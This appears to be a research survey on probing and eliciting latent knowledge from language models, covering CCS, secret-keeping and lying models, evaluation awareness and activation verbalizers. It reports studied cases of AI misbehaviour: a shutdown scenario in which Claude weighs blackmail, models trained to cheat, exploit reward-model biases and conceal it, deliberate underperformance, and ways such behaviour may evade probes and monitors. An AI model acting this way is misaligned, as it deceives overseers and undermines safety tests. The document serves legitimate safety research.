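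They then generated 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics between Llama-3.2-3B and a simulated user. At each turn, they made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to rate one state from 0 to 9. They compared the rating with the probe's score on the model's previous reply, so the question could not affect the score.

The ratings at first looked useless. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely digit, the model used on average only 1.1 to 3.9 different values per state. The probabilities of the other digits contained more information, which Martorell and Bianchi recovered by calculating the expected rating,

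E = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8 at one turn, and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 at a later one. The greedy answer is 7 both times, but the expected rating rises from 7.2 to 7.4.

The next table compares the expected ratings with the probe scores over all 400 turns. The last column gives the share of variance that the best non-decreasing curve explains.

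| State | Rank correlation, all turns | Rank correlation, first turn | Variance explained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.55 | 54% |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.26 | 12% |

Random directions of the same length gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17, so the match is specific to the trained directions. All the states except focus already showed a significant match at the first turn, so a shared drift over the conversation can't explain those three results. The researchers also replayed the same conversations while adding a state's direction to the hidden states, and the ratings moved as predicted. The text stayed the same, so the words alone can't explain this change. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the explained variance reached about 93% in the best case.

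However, steering does not establish Lindsey's last condition. Steering the model towards "happy" might directly raise the probability of high digits after a question about happiness, without the model representing anything about itself.

### From a direction to a report

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first chose a direction, then tested whether a model could learn to report it. They adapted the design from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it.

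The researchers recorded a model's hidden states for sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, projected them onto a chosen direction, and converted each projection to a label of 0 or 1. This makes the labels linearly decodable by design. They then put labelled sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label a new one.

Llama-3.1-8B learned to report its hidden states fastest and most accurately along the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, which are ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them and mostly have no clear meaning. The model reported high-variance components better than low-variance ones, but did much worse overall than an ideal observer would. Ji-An and colleagues infer that models can report only a small part of the space of their hidden states. If so, linear decodability is a poor guide to reportability,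 and a direction's meaning and variance are better guides.

But the successes may not involve access to hidden states. A model could work out from the examples that label 1 means "immoral" and then judge the new sentence by its text. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction, which left a valid direction with no consistent meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. For the first principal component, a linear classifier given only the averaged input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

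Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could shift their states along some directions on request. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested this kind of control with a stricter design on four open models. It found significant effects in some settings but concluded that the earlier results could have come from superficial mechanisms.

Fine-tuning a model to report its internal values raises the same problem. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities such as the activation of one neuron. The reports closely matched the true values on ordinary text. When the researchers replaced the neuron's value during processing, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that normally correlate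 with it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this, but the skill did not transfer to neurons or layers outside the training set.

### Will the answer be right?

Confidence is the internal state with the most practical use, and researchers can at least check whether the model's answer was right. Many studies have shown that a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of a question can predict whether the answer will be right. The probe might be detecting information specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact from memory, or it might only be detecting how hard the question is.

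In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training probes on other models' hidden states. For instance, they used a probe on Gemma's states for a question to predict whether Llama would answer it correctly. Across three models and five datasets, these probes did about as well as probes on the model's own states, except for one model on factual questions.

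The models were either both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that Gemma will succeed usually predicts Llama's success too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, the probe on the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics. These probes therefore mostly read information about the question, plus a small amount of information specific to the model when the answer depends on memory.

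Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked five open models how likely they were to answer correctly, both before and after answering. Before answering, their stated confidence predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.56 to 0.61, depending on the subject, and the best linear probes scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher. After answering, the probes' advantage was 0.07 to 0.15. Kale concludes that the models encode more about their confidence than they express. However, the probes learned from about 1,080 labelled questions per subject and could have gained the same advantage by learning which questions are hard. Because they learned to predict correctness, their success also doesn't show that the models misreport an internal sense of confidence.

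Separate probes for correctness and stated confidence avoid mixing the two. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on Qwen2.5-7B. The linear probes explained 55% of the variance in how often the model answered each question correctly and 85% of the variance in its stated confidence. Their directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04. Adding a direction for stated confidence to the models' hidden states changed the confidence they stated. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 18% to 86% as the strength of the added direction increased from −0.75 to 0.75.

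Both the report and the fact it should convey are therefore linearly decodable, even though the report is often wrong. The near-orthogonality is less informative than it seems, because the two probes were trained on different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a confidence rating. When Miao and Ungar compared average differences under the confidence prompt alone, the cosine reached 0.26. When the model had to answer and rate itself in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. The relation between the two directions depends on what the prompt asks the model to do.

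The 2026 paper *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found partly separate signals for a model's stated confidence and a calibrated measure of its confidence. Linear probes on the state just before the answer predicted both (R² = 0.39 and 0.58, respectively), and each prediction was largely independent of the other. The same state only modestly predicted whether the answer was correct (AUC = 0.59), so a model could report its internal confidence fairly well and still judge its answers poorly.

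It matters for relational linearity whether a model computes a confidence rating only when asked for one or stores it while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, by examining the line break after an answer, before the model has processed the request for a rating.

Copying the hidden state at this line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse copy raised it. Copies between trials with similar confidence had much less effect, so the shifts did not come from general disruption. The effect at the line break peaked around layers 25 and 26, while the position just before the rating became important only after layer 30. Blocking attention between positions indicated that the model retrieves the stored information rather than recomputing its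 confidence from the question and answer.

Linear probes on the stored states explained much of the variance in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities left unexplained. Part of what the model later reports is therefore linearly decodable before it is asked, as the first half of the claim predicts. The probes do not show whether the entire mapping from stored state to rating is affine.

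## What does this mean for eliciting latent knowledge?

Latent knowledge is information that a model has but does not truthfully convey in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem of extracting this information. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond.

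A neural network called the predictor predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system carries out the actions with the best-looking results. But a video can look good because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, it must somehow represent the tampering, although nothing in the video reveals it.

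Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those cases. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

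### A linear reporter

A linear probe is a very simple reporter. It only takes a weighted sum of the predictor's activations, so it can't itself compute what a person would conclude from a video. It could act as a human simulator only if the predictor already represented that conclusion.

A linear probe might be enough for the translation. In one of Christiano and colleagues' illustrations, the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault". Suppose hᵢ is the predictor's probability that the diamond is at position i. Then

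P(diamond in the vault) = Σ hᵢ, summed over all positions inside the vault

This is a linear readout with a weight of 1 for each position inside the vault and 0 for the rest. People could train it on obvious cases, and it would stay correct during a theft too subtle for them to notice, as long as the predictor stored positions the same way in both kinds of case.

Whether a linear probe can work depends on the question, though. The answer to "Does the camera show what is really there?" is yes if the diamond is both present and visible, or neither. If the predictor stores presence and visibility only as two separate directions, no linear probe can read this answer, for the same reason that none can read an exclusive-or. People could still use a linear probe to detect whether the diamond is present, then compare the result with the video themselves.

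How much linear probes can help also depends on why the model doesn't state a fact. The model may withhold the fact, stating it in response to some prompts but not others. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), for example, uses linear regression on hidden states to study information that models refuse to give. Or the fact may be unreportable, meaning that no prompt would elicit it. If reportable properties were the only ones represented linearly, probes would help with withheld facts but might fail on unreportable ones. That would be a serious limitation, because a better prompt can often elicit a withheld fact without a probe, so probes are needed most for unreportable facts.

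### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes". They recorded the hidden state for each text and subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". It minimises the average of

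L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

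Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The researchers also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to try to make the models give more wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method for finding withheld knowledge should stay accurate in this way, but the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so the results from those models don't test whether CCS does.

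*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss, and its answer to every question is the value of h. The paper also proved that one can turn any probe into a probe for an arbitrary feature without changing a symmetric version of the loss.

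The proofs don't show that a linear probe can express such a feature, or that training would find it. A linear probe can express it only if the hidden states linearly encode the exclusive-or of the feature and the final "Yes" or "No". But truth has the same structure here, because a text is true when its last word matches the right answer. So subtracting the averages can't remove the unwanted features without also removing truth.

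In experiments, training did find other features. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt only implied her opinion, nearly half of the probes still learned it on the affected examples. Two standard methods with no consistency requirement, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up the inserted words and Alice's explicit opinion.

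Alice's opinion is close to what a human simulator would report. It is useful for a language model to represent what the people in a text believe, so limiting the reporter to a linear probe doesn't rule out a human simulator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by normalising groups of similar hidden states separately, to remove prominent features unrelated to knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tries this method on some of its tests, but the results don't change its pessimistic conclusions.

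### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The model should therefore call "35 + 21 = 56" true when the prompt names Alice and false when it names Bob, and do the opposite for "35 + 21 = 66".

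The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned what the model was about to answer would give Bob's false answers, while one that had learned the truth would still give the right ones. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the probe recovers:

(probe's AUC − AUC in untruthful contexts) / (AUC in truthful contexts − AUC in untruthful contexts)

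The best method, logistic regression on pairs of hidden states (one for each possible answer), recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% in this harder test. When trained instead on all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended, CCS recovered only 15%.

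The layer made a large difference. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but some in later layers followed the model's output. Prompt wording also mattered, since replacing a single template with a varied mixture reduced the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41% in Mistral 7B.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the related goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple anomaly detector. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of about 0.95. Such a detector can flag an answer that may be false without identifying the right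 one.

These results are encouraging for withheld facts, but they provide no evidence about unreportable facts, because each model gives the true answer as soon as "Alice" replaces "Bob". The experiment is also easier than the vault problem. Alice and Bob disagree on some of the training questions, so the labels rule out a probe that reports what Bob would say. In the vault problem, the labels can't rule out the human simulator, because it agrees with every training label.

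### Models that keep secrets

Newer experiments train models to conceal what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word (such as "gold") but never says it. This design comes from the group's earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). The second gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows a coded instruction in the prompt but refuses to reveal it. To compare methods for uncovering these secrets, the researchers gave each method's output to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret.

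Prompting worked best. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets might not apply. When they asked directly about the gender or the coded instruction, these methods led to a correct guess more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which are used to read hidden states, helped less. No method worked well when the researchers asked directly for the secret word, although prompting improved when they asked for it in another language.

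Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the hidden states during the refusal often don't contain it. Where researchers read the hidden states may therefore matter as much as which method they use. The comparison did not include linear probes trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't show that such probes would do worse than prompting.

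Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did test trained probes on secretive models. They made 13 models that mention a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. For instance, some believe the user is a woman, and others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. The Apollo probe reads the hidden states of the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, not hidden states. The table gives median results for models following a prompt to lie and for the secretive models.

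| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, meaning they often ranked lies above honest answers, so part of their low accuracy comes from a threshold that no longer suited the model. The best detector, with an accuracy of 0.82, was another language model that read the written reasoning. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

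The models are also withholding these secrets rather than unable to report them, since they state them in their reasoning. Probes can therefore do badly even on facts that a model can state, and a probe's failure on an unreportable fact would not by itself show that the model stores it nonlinearly.

### From easy cases to hard ones

A probe for the vault has to work on harder cases than any in its training data. Mallen and colleagues' 75% suggests that this is possible, but in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements worked well on other simple statements and poorly on harder factual tasks, whichever prompt template the researchers used. On one of these harder tasks, which involved lists of cities, a probe trained on the task reached an AUC of about 1.0, so the truth of those statements was linearly decodable, but not along the direction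 the probe learned from simple statements. On another task, a probe trained on that task reached only about 0.8.

The choice of easy cases can help a probe transfer. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions transferred better to other subjects than probes trained on city locations, apparently because the definitions covered more topics.

Canavan and colleagues tested easy-to-hard probes alongside CCS and other methods that don't use labels, using Llama models and more realistic data. They trained the easy-to-hard probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. With Llama-3.1-70B, it distinguished malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the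 easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67.

No method worked reliably across all the tests. When the prompt for a maths problem included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On a test of whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all of them tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. Their confidence was also about as high on political values, which have no agreed right answer, as on arithmetic. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers.

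Other unsupervised methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a deliberately impossible test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. A model can report whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the unlabelled data indicates that this is the property the researchers want.

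### Does a truth probe find beliefs?

Some sceptics object that language models have no beliefs for a probe to find, because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. Representing the truth might likewise help a model predict text, so whether any model represents it is an empirical question.

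Even if a model has beliefs, a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something else, such as whether most people believe a statement. This narrower objection is harder to answer, because truth and common belief nearly coincide on questions that people can label correctly. It is the human simulator problem again, and it applies to any probe trained on human labels.

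Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it matches the truth on questions whose answers we know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logical relations, for example between a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when choosing its output.

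CCS can find Alice's opinion because it enforces only a small part of coherence. A probe that transfers poorly to harder tasks fails uniformity. Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention, and the result can depend on the probe. Mallen and colleagues found that intervening along the difference between average hidden states affected the models' output far more than intervening along directions from logistic regression.

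Another reply is to infer beliefs from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model when its answers to related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass such consistency checks more often. This supports attributing beliefs to models, but the method relies on what the model says, so it can't identify a belief the model can't report.

Whether the predictor has beliefs may not matter for the vault, because Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to convey facts about the diamond and the camera, not about what the AI is trying to do. The objection matters more for lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or be repeating a learned response. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained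 to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

### An experiment on unreportable facts

An experiment on unreportable facts would first have to show that the model has the information. Researchers usually do this by getting the model to state it somewhere, which would make the fact reportable. Cooney and colleagues describe the same circularity with hidden beliefs, where proving that a model holds one is itself a form of lie detection. In one test, they asked models to translate first-person sentences into French, in which some word endings depend on the speaker's gender, and checked whether the translations matched the gender the models had learned. A similar test could show that a model uses a fact without asking the model to state it. The labels would have to come from outside the model, for example from a simulated vault whose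 true state the researchers know.

Researchers would also have to try hard to get the model to report the fact. A direct question isn't enough, because prefilled replies and other languages worked well on secretive models. Even if every prompt they tried failed, another might succeed, so they could only conclude that the methods they tried didn't work. Fine-tuning the model to answer would be a stronger test, but it might create the ability to report, as with the number comparisons.

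The probe's training data should include only cases that a person could label, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe, should fit those labels as well as the truth does. The test cases should then be ones where a person would believe something false. Otherwise, a successful probe might only be predicting what people would believe.

Researchers would also need a comparison with reportable facts in the same model, matched for difficulty and for how often they matter to the model's predictions. They would train linear and nonlinear probes on both sets of facts. If both kinds of probe succeeded on the reportable facts but only the nonlinear ones succeeded on the unreportable facts, that would be evidence that reportability matters for linear decodability. They would need about 40 facts of each kind to reliably distinguish a decodable share of 80% from one of 50%.

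If researchers create the facts by fine-tuning, they should mix in plenty of unrelated text. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues did not do this for two of their three kinds of model, and the secret word became unrealistically easy to read from the hidden states.

Balcells and colleagues decoded belief states from language models, and these states already meet the conditions on labels and use. The easiest next step would be to ask those models to report their belief states.

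## Can internal states that a model never voices be detected?

A model can leave both facts and temporary states unvoiced. For example, it may represent a conversation as a test, or settle on an answer before writing out its reasoning. As with facts, the model could voice some of these states if asked, but there may be others that no prompt would elicit. A tool that detects the first kind may still miss the second.

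Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation of its situation as a test. Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better whenever it has this awareness. Developers can count how often a model writes that a scenario looks like a test, but this count misses awareness the model doesn't write down. Asking the model is not a good check either, because asking whether something looks like a test suggests that it is one (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds that a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not combined during the task, and that a deceptive model might answer falsely.

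### A blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readings taken during this test, before the model had written anything. The J-lens lists the words a hidden state disposes the model to say. These included "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

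Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by removing the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

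The interpretability specialist who reviewed the work for Anthropic offered a simpler explanation for this result. Removing the J-lens directions for these words should stop the model from writing "this is a test", and that sentence makes a refusal more likely once it is in the text. The experiment may therefore have changed behaviour by changing what the model wrote, rather than by removing its unvoiced recognition that it was being tested.

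The reviewer still expected some direct effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate in those runs had been 7%, the rate after the removal, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 2%. This calculation assumes the runs are independent and otherwise similar, which they may not be. Either way, Sonnet 4.5 could voice evaluation awareness, since it did so in most runs.

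Another experiment found a reaction that did not show in the model's text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer to favor the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" rose in the J-lens immediately afterwards. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. When the researchers instead made it state a factual error, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

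### Models with implanted aims

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which led it to misbehave in other ways too. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, started its reply with "I", and read the J-lens at that word. Words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared often, but almost never in a comparison model without the training. These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing unusual.

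The second model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on text claiming that reward models score such recipes higher, and it had learned to conceal this reason. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there for the comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them in the second model.

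The second result impressed the reviewer more, because a broadly misaligned model probably has an easily found direction for misalignment. But narrow training may make a model constantly represent the subject of that training. The way researchers build such models may therefore explain why the traces are so visible on unrelated prompts, and an aim that arose during normal training could be harder to detect.

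Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space altogether. This is plausible because they found that Claude's line breaks did not depend on the J-space. The lens should detect deliberate scheming in an unfamiliar situation, but a habit that training has reinforced thousands of times may leave no words in the J-space. An empty readout would then be falsely reassuring.

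### Answers that come before the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early the final answer is present in the hidden states of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires multi-step reasoning about graduate-level science. At each point in the chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer by applying a probe to the hidden states, by using a prompt to force an immediate answer, and by having another language model either guess from the text so far or decline.

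On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers were usually correct from the start of the reasoning, well before the answer could be inferred from the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of these responses, to a question about a historical term, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning there seems to have helped the model reach its answer.

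The probe was not an ordinary linear one. It scored each position t in the reasoning, turned the scores into weights aₜ that add up to one, and classified the weighted average of the hidden states hₜ:

p = softmax(W Σ aₜhₜ + b), where aₜ is proportional to exp(q·hₜ)

W, b and q are learned. Because the weights depend on the hidden states, the prediction is not a linear function of those states. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary *Reasoning Theater* that this probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions on MMLU. Linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 32%, where chance is 25%. This gap doesn't imply that the model stores its answer nonlinearly, because the answer may be present in linear form at only a few tokens. The attention weights can pick out those tokens, whereas a single-token probe has to work wherever it is applied.

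The model could also have voiced these answers, since it gave them when forced to. Goodfire says that "performative" reasoning is not necessarily deceptive, because training rewards the final answer and gives the model little incentive to state it early or to stop. A confident probe also doesn't prove that the answer is settled. On a question about Python, the probe predicted one option until the reasoning mentioned a difference between versions of the language, when both the text and the probe switched to another. But on easy questions the remaining reasoning rarely mattered. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

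### Turning hidden states into sentences

A multiple-choice answer has only four values, so a probe can be trained for each. But an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Activation verbalizers address this by describing a hidden state in ordinary sentences. The simplest kind inserts the hidden state into a prompt in place of a word and has a language model continue the text. Others are trained to answer questions about hidden states, such as what language a text is in.

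Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions or labels. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short text z, and the reconstructor has to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the squared distance between h and the reconstruction r(z), and the researchers report the share of variance explained:

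1 − (average of |h − r(z)|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. To make the texts readable, they first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which brought the share to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. Nothing in the objective requires the texts to be true or even meaningful, but paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. The reconstructor was therefore not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

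The descriptions revealed evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not voice. The researchers described the hidden states at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced awareness. The rate was 4% in real coding sessions, where both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a direction for being tested raised it.

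These rates don't measure how often the model represents a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model stated it, and even descriptions of tokens next to such statements didn't mention it.

J-lens scores partly match the NLA's flags. Gurnee and colleagues scored about 800 positions by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. The score separated the positions the NLA had flagged as aware from the rest with an AUC of 0.85. Flags were rare, though, at 198 in about 94,000 positions. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the rest, or about 65 false alarms for every hit. Such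 a score is therefore better for comparing sets of transcripts than for identifying single moments.

One experiment tested whether a description captured something the model used. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the hidden state at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the words in the answer.

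### Is the description about the model or its input?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can guess. The NLA for Opus 4.6 usually got the general theme of the text Opus was reading right, but it often made false claims about the details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about unvoiced thoughts this way.

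Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier verbalizers, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). In a common test, the verbalizer must give a fact about the subject of a text, such as a country's currency, from the hidden states alone. On six kinds of fact, LIT averaged 64% with Llama-3.1-8B and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also scored 64% when it read the original text without access to the hidden states. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and answers based on these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%. A verbalizer can therefore pass the usual tests by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

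To separate the two models' knowledge, they taught the target model facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts, and to zero when they invented the countries too. They then taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead. It named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time from the hidden states of a model that had never learned them. There were at most ten foods to choose from, so some of the correct answers were luck, but the rest must have come from the verbalizer.

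These results are strong evidence that a correct description need not come from the hidden state, but weaker evidence that verbalizers miss information the state contains. When both models had learned the invented facts, a linear probe scored only 18% to 38%, about as badly as the verbalizers, so the facts may have been hard to read from those states by any method.

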